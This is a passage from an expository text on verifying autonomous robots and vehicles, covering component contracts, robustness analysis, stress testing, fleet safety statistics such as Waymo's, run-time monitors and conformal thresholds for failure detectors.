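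Contracts can also be circular. The cameras may guarantee recognition only at speeds below 2 m/s, while the agent may guarantee speeds below 2 m/s only if the cameras work. Each guarantee assumes the other, so the contracts alone prove neither. Engineers can resolve this by induction over time. Both guarantees hold at the start, when the vehicle is at rest. If engineers can then show that both will hold at the next step whenever both have held so far, the guarantees hold throughout.

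*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes this approach for a planetary rover, with contracts in first-order logic and a different verification method for each of four components. It leaves open how to weigh proofs against tests and how to be sure that different methods checked the same property.

The camera contract is the weakest part of the table because it describes a learned component. Sifakis and Harel call a proof that assumes such a contract "relative verification". They consider it the best verification available for such a mixed system, because they believe that nobody can formally verify the learned parts. That is a little too strong, since the competition results show that tools can verify some properties of some networks. But nobody can at present formally verify "report every person from 5 metres".

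With a relative proof, the team knows which causes to check after a collision. If the vehicle hits someone, then the cameras missed the person, another assumption failed, or the real vehicle differs from the model. The team can't learn from the proof how often the vehicle will hit people. Suppose the vehicle meets 200 people a day on 250 days a year, and the cameras miss one person in 100,000. The cameras will miss somebody about once every two years, and most of those people will probably step aside.

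The team has to measure that rate per person, not per image, because misses of the same person can be correlated. For example, a worker in a grey coat in front of a grey wall is hard to see in every image. If the cameras missed a person in 1% of images, the probability of ten misses in a row would be 10⁻²⁰ only if the misses were independent.

### Calculating which deviations a design tolerates

An ordinary proof shows that a design satisfies a property if the environment behaves as assumed. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, by Changjian Zhang, David Garlan and Eunsuk Kang (2020), defines a system's robustness as the largest set of deviations from that assumed behaviour under which the system still guarantees the property.

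The calculation starts with a model of the machine, a model of its normal environment and a safety property. The tool allows the environment's modelled events to occur in any order, then removes every sequence that could lead to a violation. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption about the environment under which the machine is safe. Removing the normal behaviours from this set leaves the deviations that the machine can tolerate.

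Suppose the delivery vehicle must never open its gripper unless the recipient is holding the package. Normally the recipient takes hold and then presses a button. One design releases the package when someone presses the button, and another also requires a pull on the package at that moment.

| What the recipient does | Button only | Button and pull |
|---|---|---|
| Takes hold, presses twice | Safe | Safe |
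| Takes hold, never presses | Safe | Safe |
| Presses before taking hold | Drops the package | Safe |
| Takes hold, lets go, then presses | Drops the package | Safe |

The second design is more robust. The table's second row can mislead readers. The property concerns only dropped packages, so a vehicle that "tolerates" a recipient who never presses the button may still stand there until evening.

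For a formula, this takes only algebra. In the earlier example, a 50-metre gap is still enough if the front car brakes at up to 11 m/s² instead of 8, or if the rear car takes up to 0.68 seconds to respond instead of 0.5. If both happen, the rear car needs a gap of about 57 metres. If a list gives the two tolerances separately, readers may wrongly assume that both hold at once.

In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023), Rômulo Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues instead describe deviations as extra steps that the environment might take, and calculate which sets of extra steps are safe. Their examples include a radiation-therapy interface and a voting machine. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), Zhang, Kang and colleagues study learned controllers by searching simulations for small deviations that break a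 requirement. This method works on systems too complex for an exact calculation, but failing to find such a deviation doesn't prove that none exists.

All these methods vary events or quantities that are already in the model. If the model contains only a hand, a button and a pull, the analysis can't cover a pallet that leans against the package and produces the same pull. Calculated tolerance therefore helps much more with unusual behaviour by things in the model than with kinds of object that nobody included.

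### The debris-removal study

Farrell and colleagues applied several of these methods to the robot arm for catching space debris, whose grasping software they had developed earlier. The arm is meant to find a good place to grip the nozzle of an old rocket motor, take hold and pull the motor closer. Of the 20 formalised requirements, the researchers proved five with Dafny, a program verifier, and monitored eight during tests, including one they had also proved.

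The researchers translated the original Python code into a Dafny model, and the proofs are about that model. Dafny lacked some of the library functions, so they wrote simplified versions. The model also calculates with exact real numbers. One requirement they proved is that the filtered camera data is never empty. In the model, if a filter would remove every point, it returns the unfiltered data instead. This meets the requirement, but the next component may then receive a lot of background.

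The translation from English into logic also left gaps. One requirement is for "several" candidate grasping points, but its formal version requires only that their number be at least zero, so a program that never found any would satisfy it. Another limits how far the arm pulls the target. Its formal version has no unit, and the paper gives the same limits in metres in one place and in centimetres in another. A proof tool can't detect either problem because it checks only the formula.

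For the monitored requirements, the researchers ran the arm in simulation and on a physical test rig, then checked the recorded logs. In the fault-injection experiment they describe, the gripper applied 40 newtons of force instead of 180, and the target slipped out. The monitors for grip force and pulling distance both flagged the violation. Because the monitors worked from logs after the run, they could not have made the arm tighten its grip.

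Two requirements held in simulation but failed on the hardware. The arm's safety mode did not allow the full pull, so the researchers lowered the minimum from 0.3 to 0.2. The gripper could not always reach the required 180 newtons, which turned out to be its maximum, so they changed the requirement to between 100 and 180, based on experiments. Weakening a requirement to suit the hardware is reasonable if the new version is still enough for the task. In orbit, that would depend on whether 100 newtons can hold a target that is heavier than the one in the laboratory or moves differently.

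Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless before contact, which held because nobody set the target moving. Real debris often tumbles, and the researchers say a deployed system would need a way to determine whether its target was motionless.

### Whether anyone can verify the whole system

Sifakis and Harel claim that formal verification of an autonomous system's global properties "is not feasible". They start from systems with an arbitrary number of components. Even if each component has only finitely many states, whether a property holds for every possible number of components can be undecidable, meaning no program can answer every such question correctly. Systems of moving vehicles that reorganise themselves are even harder to verify.

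Undecidability rules out a general method, but particular systems may still have proofs. For example, four vehicles at a four-way stop can deadlock if each must give way to a vehicle on its right. Only the first vehicle on each road matters, so there are 15 ways in which at least one vehicle can be waiting. In 14 of them, some vehicle has nobody on its right and may go. In the remaining case, vehicles are waiting on all four roads, and a rule that the vehicle from the north then goes first removes the deadlock. This proof holds for queues of any length.

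The following-distance rule also extends to any number of cars. If every car keeps the required distance from the one ahead, and none brakes harder than 8 m/s², no car in the column hits another from behind. Both results cover a whole group of vehicles because the design is simple enough for a local argument to extend to the group. A team can also limit the check to a fixed number of vehicles. For example, a factory with four delivery vehicles can check a model of four, and repeat the check with five before it buys another.

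Sifakis and Harel accept proofs about subsystems, such as collision avoidance or an overtaking protocol, under stated conditions about how these fit into the whole. Their claim is most convincing for properties that involve people, where the main obstacle is the lack of an adequate model, which they also mention. No one has a faithful model of everyone who might walk through a yard, but the team can use a crude one in which a person may move in any direction at any moment at up to 1.5 m/s. A proof against that model covers inattentive, drunk and malicious people, as long as they stay within that speed. For the proof to hold, the vehicle must not drive at full speed towards anyone less than 4.875 metres ahead, so it may hardly move in a busy yard.

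## Testing for surprises and estimating how many remain

A proof about the delivery vehicle covers only what its model contains, so the team also has to run the vehicle and observe it. Harel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about his own code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". They add that people who watch a system in operation notice things they never thought to require or forbid. The team has to provoke failures that nobody listed in advance and, once it stops finding them, estimate how many remain.

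### Varying the scenarios

In the simulation set-up that Sifakis and Harel propose, the monitor sends its results back to the scenario generator, which can then steer later runs towards risky situations. The monitor needs exact data, such as the distance between two vehicles at every moment. Companies often build simulators on game engines, which produce convincing pictures but may not supply such data in a usable form.

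The yard's thirty yes-or-no conditions have too many combinations to test them all, but a team can choose eight runs that include all four combinations of values for every pair of conditions. If two conditions together are enough to cause a failure, at least one of these runs will contain them. Even a failure that needs six particular conditions should appear fairly soon in random testing. Each random run has a 1 in 64 chance of containing all six, so 300 runs have about a 99% chance of including them at least once. Failures that depend on exact timing, or on a condition nobody listed, are harder to find than those caused by a combination of listed conditions.

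In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman reports that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, where people wear yellow. A tester who varied only the number of pedestrians and their speed would not have found the problem.

Harel and colleagues want a way to measure behavioural coverage, meaning how much of the combined behaviour of the system and its surroundings the tests have exercised. Sifakis and Harel propose grouping situations by which participants constrain one another. Situations in which three vehicles follow each other in a lane belong to one group, wherever they occur on the map, if the speeds and gaps are similar enough. The team can then count the groups it has tested. It is hard to decide what counts as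 similar enough. In the earlier example, where the safe following distance was 43 metres, gaps of 42 and 44 metres are almost the same, but only the longer one is safe.

### Passing between two posts

In the earlier example of the two posts, suppose the delivery vehicle is 80 centimetres wide and the posts are 90 centimetres apart. In an ordinary test, the team watches the vehicle drive between the posts and records a pass. If the team also has a log of what the vehicle perceived, its verdict on the same successful drive can be quite different depending on what the log contains.

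| What the vehicle's log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Two posts, 90 cm apart | A real pass |
| Two posts, 120 cm apart | The same error could send it into a gap that is too narrow |
| One post and a shadow | It avoided one post and missed the other by luck |
| Two people standing still | It drove within 5 cm of what it took for people |

The last case is a failure even though the vehicle touched nothing, because it would presumably drive just as close to real people.

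The team needs to know the true positions to use such a log. A simulator provides them automatically, and somebody can measure them in the yard. The vehicle also needs a list of objects to log, and a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not contain one. Developers can train the network to output a list, but they have to check that the steering depends on it.

### Changing a passed scenario slightly

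The team can then move the posts to 75 centimetres apart and run the test again. This time the vehicle should stop. If the team instead keeps the original spacing and paints the posts grey, the vehicle should still drive through. This is metamorphic testing, in which testers make a small change to a scenario and check whether it affects the system's behaviour as expected. They don't need to know the ideal path for either run, only how the two runs should compare.

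Sifakis and Harel hope that such relations will greatly reduce the number of tests. If two scenarios should satisfy the same properties, testing one of them could cover both. But a team that skips tests because it trusts a relation no longer tests the relation itself. If it assumes that coat colour makes no difference and tests only blue coats, it will miss the fault that Koopman's team found. It should therefore run both versions for at least a random sample of the changes it considers harmless.

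Some small changes in a scene should greatly change how a system behaves. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The two images may differ mainly in whether the pole goes into the ground. At the fixed sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but at the worker's sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

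### Searching for the likeliest failure

Most random simulation runs are uneventful, so adaptive stress testing uses a second program to search for failures. At each step, this program chooses the disturbances, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. It scores a run highly if the system fails or comes close to failing, and uses the scores to choose the next runs. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

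Any vehicle will fail if the disturbances are absurd enough, so the score also depends on how probable they are. If *p₁, p₂, …* are the probabilities of the disturbances at each step, the program looks for a failing run with the largest product *p₁ × p₂ × …*. Suppose it finds that the delivery vehicle hits a worker who makes a series of leaps, and that the probability of those leaps is one in a billion. It then finds a collision in which a worker steps backwards (1 in 100) just as the cameras lose her for half a second (1 in 1,000). If the two events are independent, they coincide in 1 of 100,000 encounters. This is 10,000 times more probable than the leaps, so the program ranks the second collision higher, and the team should fix it first.

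The search can also start from a failure that another method found. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* suggests using tests to further explore errors found through formal verification, and the deadlock on the fire route would be a good candidate.

A list of likely failures doesn't give the overall failure rate. To estimate that, the team can simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Suppose somebody steps backwards in front of the vehicle in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and the team simulates only those encounters. If 20 of 100,000 runs end in a collision, the rate is 1 in 5,000 for these encounters and 1 in 5 million for all encounters. This takes 0.1% of the runs needed to simulate all encounters, but the result covers only this kind of collision. Its accuracy also depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000, which somebody has to measure in the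 yard.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

In a conventional simulator, programmers build every object and specify how it moves. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings of driving. It predicts what the sensors would register after each action, and engineers can use it to simulate situations that the recordings do not contain. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, generates consistent video from several camera views. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, also generates laser scanner readings, and the company's examples included a tornado and an elephant.

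Learned simulators make it easy to produce rare events, but the network has few recordings of those events to learn from. A simulated elephant may look right but reflect the laser incorrectly or change direction too fast. Conventional simulators have a similar weakness. When one test car went to Australia, it misjudged the distance to kangaroos because its software calculated distance as if an animal's feet were always on the ground. Simulated driving would not have revealed the mistake, however many miles it covered, unless the simulation included hopping animals.

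There is some evidence that simulated crash rates can match real ones. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) describes a formula for how driving behaviour varies, including rare and dangerous behaviour. The formula fitted recordings of human drivers in Germany and the United States, as well as several sets of recordings of automated cars, including Waymo's. Simulations based on it produced crash rates per million miles consistent with real crash statistics. This result supports the use of simulated traffic, but it doesn't show that a generated image affects a camera system as a real scene would.

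A simulator can also match the real rate of near misses while getting individual scenes wrong. Suppose the delivery vehicle's team stages 200 scenes in the yard and runs the same scenes in a simulator, with 20 near misses in each. If only 8 scenes end in a near miss in both, the simulator missed 12 of the 20 real near misses and produced 12 false ones. A developer who wants to rely on a simulator should therefore compare individual scenes as well as totals. This comparison still covers only scenes that somebody can stage safely, which excludes the tornado.

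### The rule of three

After enough corrections, the team may reach a long stretch without any failure. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The probability of seeing none in *n* miles is then

*e*^(−*λn*)

The usual standard is 95% confidence, which rules out any failure rate *λ* at which *n* miles without a failure would have a probability below 5%. Setting *e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives *λn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After *n* miles without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. This "rule of three" also works for separate trials. If the vehicle handles 60 randomly chosen variations of the two posts correctly, we can claim with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than 5% of such variations.

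Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

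A safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet ten times as safe would still have a 26% chance of at least one death. If one death occurs, meeting the same standard takes about 435 million miles in total.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is better than human drivers, and repeated the calculations for less serious events.

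| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet can therefore show a difference in injuries long before it can show one in deaths. Larger differences also take fewer miles to detect.

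Large commercial fleets accumulate distance much faster than test fleets. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's 13,437 licensed taxis as an illustration. They drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. An automated fleet of the same size would need to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was at least as low. This would take five months, during which the fleet would be carrying passengers before that safety level had been shown.

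The delivery vehicle's team has no such fleet. To show that the cameras miss fewer than 1 person in 100,000, it would need 300,000 encounters without a miss. That would take six years at 200 encounters a day and 250 working days a year, so the team would do better to stage encounters.

### The chance that the next surprise is new

The rule of three is for records without failures. A team with many recorded surprises can use the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

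If the delivery vehicle has recorded 600 surprises, and 30 of them are of types that occur only once, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is about 30/600, or 5%. This estimate treats an entry chosen at random from the record as if it had come last. Its type would have been new if no other entry shared it, which is true of 30 of the 600 entries. If the vehicle has two surprises a day, the team should expect a new type about once every ten working days.

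The uncertainty in this estimate depends partly on how many types occur exactly twice. If 20 types do, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 2% to 8%.

This method suits unexpected events well because nobody has to know what the missing types are or how many there are. But it assumes that surprises are independent draws from a mix that stays the same. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 stalled hundreds of Waymo cars at once. If the operator of a fleet with our 600 recorded surprises logged 300 stalled cars as separate entries, the estimate would drop from 5% to 3.3% without any new information about other types. The operator should count the power cut as one event.

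The result also depends on how finely the team divides surprises into types. New types will seem rare if every blocked route counts as the same type, but almost every surprise will count as a new type if the team distinguishes a wet cardboard box from a dry one. A sensible rule is to group surprises that the same correction would deal with. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be, and it leaves out surprises that neither the vehicle nor a person noticed.

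### When fixing surprises hardly helps

Each correction may not make a vehicle noticeably safer. Koopman (2018) used two imaginary cases to show why in a talk at a NASA workshop. In both, a fleet meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion miles in testing, so it records about 1,000 surprises. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate.

| | Few common types | Many rare types |
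|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Types seen in testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Result of fixing every type seen | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |
| Chance that the next surprise is new, before any fixes | Almost 0 | About 99% |

In the second case, the developers correct about 1,000 faults, but the fleet is only 1% safer. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because rare types together make up a large share of the total. The developers can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which case they are in, but not the number of surprises, which is the same in both.

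A real fleet probably has both common and rare types of surprise. If a few common types account for half its surprises and a huge number of rare types account for the rest, correcting the common ones doubles the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 2 million. After that, the distance barely increases, so extrapolating from the early improvement would be too optimistic.

One reason to expect many rare types of surprise is that faults can arise from combinations of subsystems. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact in a new way, and puts the number of places where a problem could occur at 100⁶, or a trillion. This counts each group of six many times, and there are actually about 1.2 billion different groups. Most presumably cause no trouble, but a team could not examine even a small fraction of them one by one.

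Koopman's calculation assumes that each correction removes only one type of surprise. An industry figure interviewed by Tech Brew (2026) said that people can reason through new situations after six hours of driver's education. If a vehicle could do this, one improvement would cover many types that it had never met. The delivery vehicle's rule of stopping for anything it does not understand is a simpler example of a single change that covers many types. The heavy-tail argument therefore applies most strongly to developers who add training examples for one situation at a time.

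Even that may fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that networks trained to do the whole driving task are hard to correct once they have learned the wrong behavior, but says the cause is still unclear. He also thinks it will easily take developers a decade to catch enough rare situations to make the remaining risk acceptable, if they ever do.

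### What fleet records show

Waymo has published safety data on 170.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to December 2025 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *AV Safety Incidents, Near-Misses, and Lessons Learned from Production Deployments*. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison of the first 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same areas. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. A separate study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

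These differences are large, and the mileage is enough to take the injury results seriously. But Waymo took part in both studies, so neither is independent.

CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles before we can trust the trend lines* (2025) argued that the 96 million miles Waymo's data then covered were far too few for a valid comparison of death rates. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about 1.9 deaths in 170.7 million miles. Even if the fleet had no deaths over that distance, we could be only 84% confident that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The human rate includes every road death, whoever caused it, so the fleet's count must too. In Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman objected to headlines about saving lives when the evidence was about less serious crashes.

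The result also depends on which human drivers the robotaxis are compared with. Koopman (2024) notes that the death rate per mile in the worst American state is 3.4 times that in the best, and that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old. Some deaths involve drunk drivers, and many human drivers have older cars without automatic braking. A robotaxi might be safer than the average driver but no safer than a sober one in a new car. Kalra and Paddock point out that many crashes go unreported, perhaps 60% according to one study. If a robotaxi company reports every scrape and human drivers don't, a simple comparison of minor crashes will make the robotaxis look worse than they are.

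An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that this can happen even if total harm falls. If a fleet prevented ten deaths among passengers but caused five more among cyclists, the cyclists would have good reason to object even though fewer people died overall.

### Updates and new cities

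All these estimates describe a particular system in a particular environment. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says the mileage calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replies that every software update may invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may come as often as once a week.

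Even a huge fleet can't solve this by driving more. Ten thousand cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 42 million miles a week, so they would need six and a half weeks with the same software to reach 275 million miles. A company can still count older miles if it can show, through a separate argument with its own evidence, that an update did not make the cars more dangerous. An update also removes some types of surprises and may add others, so developers should combine surprises from before and after it in one Good–Turing estimate only if they have checked that the mix is similar.

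A new city changes both the hazards and the human death rate that the system is compared with. If human drivers there have 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09, the system must drive about 500 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. Miles driven in the old cities count towards that total only if the new streets are similar enough.

A combined record can hide the change. Suppose a fleet has recorded 600 surprises in its old cities, 30 of them of types seen only once. In its first month in a new city it records 40 more, 12 of them of types that occur nowhere else in the record. If none of the 30 old types recurs, the combined estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is 42 in 640, or 6.6%, only slightly above the 5% for the old cities. In the new city alone, the chance is closer to 12 in 40, or 30%.

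## Detecting at run time that an assumption has failed

The delivery vehicle can respond to a failed assumption only if something on board detects the failure. An estimate of how often new surprises occur does not help it detect one. For example, the proof that the vehicle stops in time assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second. If somebody cycles towards the vehicle at 5 metres per second, it would need 11 metres to stop in time instead of 4.875.

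A run-time monitor detects a failed assumption by comparing what happens during operation with a stated property or assumption. It checks only the current run, so it avoids the enormous number of combinations that a model checker cannot handle. It can also monitor software whose code the team has never seen. The main kinds of monitor differ in what they compare.

| What the monitor checks | What it computes | Example of what it misses |
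|---|---|---|
| A stated assumption | Whether a measured value is within its limit | A cyclist hidden behind a parked van |
| Component health | Whether a part responds on time and passes a self-test | A working camera that faces low sun |
| Agreement between sensors | The difference between two measurements of the same thing | An error that affects both sensors equally |
| Results of the vehicle's own actions | The difference between the predicted and measured result | Wear on the floor, which nobody predicted |
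| Familiarity of the input | Its distance from the training data | A mirrored sheet that reflects an ordinary yard |

### Turning a separation distance into a monitor

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, contains a formula for the minimum distance between a robot and a person. According to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the formula covers the person's movement, the robot's reaction and stopping distances, an intrusion distance, and the uncertainty in both positions. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates much of this specification. Part 1 of the standard excludes applications on mobile platforms, so the delivery vehicle's team can use the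 formula but can't certify the vehicle under that part.

Let *v* be the vehicle's speed. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, brakes that achieve 1.6 m/s² and people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s, the minimum distance, leaving aside intrusion and uncertainty, is

*d(v) = 1.5(0.5 + v/1.6) + 0.5v + v²/3.2*

This gives 4.875 metres at 2 m/s, as before, and 2.5 metres at 1 m/s. If the cameras' estimate of a person's position can be off by 10 centimetres and the vehicle's estimate of its own position by 5 centimetres, the distance at 2 m/s rises to 5.025 metres. The cameras are guaranteed to report people only within 5 metres, so the vehicle would have to drive slightly slower.

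The obvious requirement is that the distance *D* to the nearest person is always at least *d(v)*. But *d(0)* is 0.75 metres, so a worker who takes a package from the stationary vehicle would set off the alarm. The team therefore limits the requirement to a moving vehicle. In signal temporal logic, which adds timed operators to statements about measured quantities, it becomes

***G** (v > 0 → D ≥ d(v))*

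where **G** means "always" and the arrow means "implies". The monitor can read the speed and distance ten times a second and calculate the margin *D − d(v)*. At 2 m/s, with a person 5.2 metres away, the margin is 32.5 centimetres. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that generates such monitors and reports the margin as well as a yes or no. A shrinking margin can give a warning before any violation occurs.

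Requirements about the future are harder to monitor. Suppose the vehicle must come to rest within 2 seconds of the margin becoming negative. The library rewrites this rule to refer only to the past. Under the new rule, if the margin was negative 2 seconds ago, the vehicle must have been at rest at some moment since then. The monitor detects a violation 2 seconds after the margin becomes negative, when the vehicle may already have hit someone, so the rule is better for discovering weak brakes than for preventing that collision. On a day when nobody enters the yard, the vehicle satisfies the rule without any test of its brakes, and the library has a separate measure for such cases.

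Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, built a distance monitor for a contest in a simulated warehouse. Contestants could get the highest score even if their robot hit a worker, because the scoring covered only the finished orders. The monitor read speeds and distances 100 times a second. For a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person at 1.5 m/s, it required a distance of 7.35 metres, which allowed 1 second for the sensors to trigger a stop, 1.5 seconds for the robot to stop and an extra 2.6 metres. It detected a violation as a robot was about to hit a worker. But the monitor got exact positions from the simulator, which a monitor in a real warehouse can't do. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used a depth camera and warns that an object blocking its view could lead to a wrong distance. If the delivery vehicle's monitor relies on the same cameras as its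 driving agent, both will miss a person those cameras can't see.

Engineers can generate the monitor's code from written requirements. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, connected three tools that translate requirements in restricted English into temporal logic and then into C code with a predictable running time. The generated monitor sends a message only when it detects a violation, so a crashed monitor looks the same as one that has detected no violation, unless the team also makes the monitor send a regular signal that it is running.

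A monitor can also check a command before the robot carries it out. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, tested this on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. Their monitor let the robot start driving only when the arm was in a safe position and rejected new arm movements while the robot was driving. They did not have to change the driving or arm software. The monitor has to follow each task from request to result, because blocking a progress message hides the progress without stopping the robot. It also adds delay by holding each message until it receives a verdict. In their tests, which ran tasks one after another, the added time grew roughly in proportion to the number of identical tasks. A robot that runs several tasks at once might have longer delays, since all the messages wait for the same connection.

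### Health checks, sensor comparisons and failed predictions

Marron and colleagues recommend confirming that components work before the system needs them. The delivery vehicle could press its bumper switch against a post every morning and make one test stop. During the day, a health monitor checks that each component sends data on time and that the values are physically possible. The monitor can detect a dead camera but not a working camera whose images the software can't interpret. The figures painted on the yard's walls help detect some of these failures.

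Two sensors measuring the same distance never agree exactly, so the team has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 10 centimetres for a camera and 3 centimetres for a laser scanner. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4 centimetres. If they are also normally distributed, the difference will exceed three standard deviations, or about 31 centimetres, in about 0.3% of comparisons while both sensors are working properly. When the difference exceeds that threshold because a sensor has failed, the monitor can't determine which one is wrong, though a third sensor would allow a vote. If both sensors are mounted on the same bracket and it bends, they may agree on the wrong distance.

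The vehicle can also check whether its actions have the predicted effect. Marron and colleagues contrast this with a fly that keeps trying to escape through a closed window. If the vehicle brakes and slows at 1.2 m/s² instead of at least 1.6, something is wrong, even if the team never thought of the cause, such as wet leaves, worn brakes or an unusually heavy package. The check needs a fixed limit, because if the vehicle keeps adjusting its prediction to its latest measurements, slowly wearing brakes will never produce a large gap between the predicted and measured braking.

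Longer tasks need a prediction of progress. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) applies this idea to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Linear formulas use the network's internal values to estimate how much of the task is complete, and a monitor compares this estimate with the expected progress. The method needs only recordings of successful runs, so nobody has to collect examples of every failure. But the estimate depends on the network's interpretation of the scene, so progress may look normal even if the network mistakes one package for another.

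### Inputs unlike the training data

Unlike these checks, a detector can test whether the cameras are showing something new by calculating how far an image is from the training data. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the team records the mean and spread of each feature over the training images. If an image differs from the mean by 3 standard deviations in one feature and by 4 in another, and the two are uncorrelated, its distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

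The general version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlations. Bright images of the yard usually contain sharp shadows, so a bright image without shadows can be far from the training data even though brightness and a lack of shadows are each common on their own.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) calculates this distance from the last layer of a vision-language-action model and pairs it with a second detector, because the two detect different kinds of failure. *RC-NF* (2026) instead learns how a robot and the object it handles normally move together, and flags improbable movements. In the delivery vehicle, such a detector might flag a package sliding out of the gripper even when each image looks ordinary on its own.

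An unfamiliar input, such as the first Christmas lights in the yard, may be harmless. Detection also depends on the choice of features. If the network learned to ignore everything except people and vehicles, its features may barely change when an open pit appears ahead.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

These detectors produce a score, and the team has to choose a threshold for triggering an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays below a stated value *α*. The team sorts *n* scores from normal situations that it did not use for training. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

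With 999 scores and a rate of 1%, *k* is 990. If all orderings of these scores and the score of the next normal situation are equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 1,000th. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 1%. This reasoning works for any score and any distribution. However, the 1% is an average over possible sets of 999 scores. For one particular set, the true rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

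Statisticians use the term exchangeability for the assumption about orderings. An unexpected event violates this assumption because its score doesn't come from the same source as the 999 normal scores. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unexpected events. A detector that gave every image a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of unexpected events.

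Normal conditions can also violate the assumption. If the team collected its scores in summer, the first snow may raise every score and produce an alarm at almost every check. That may be the right response, since the vehicle has never driven in snow, but the alarm rate is no longer 1%. Consecutive images are also so similar that 999 taken within a minute contain much less information than 999 from different days.

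### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of unexpected situations and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. It checks once a second, and one check in 100,000 is unexpected. In an hour it makes 3,600 checks, so it produces about 36 false alarms. It makes a correct alarm only about once every 28 hours. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

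or about one in 1,000. If the vehicle stopped for two minutes at every alarm, it would need 72 minutes of stops per hour and would never finish a delivery. People who had to check these alarms would soon stop taking them seriously.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 normal checks. Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference to the share of alarms that are real. Conformal prediction can't guarantee a false-alarm rate that low with fewer than 99,999 normal scores.

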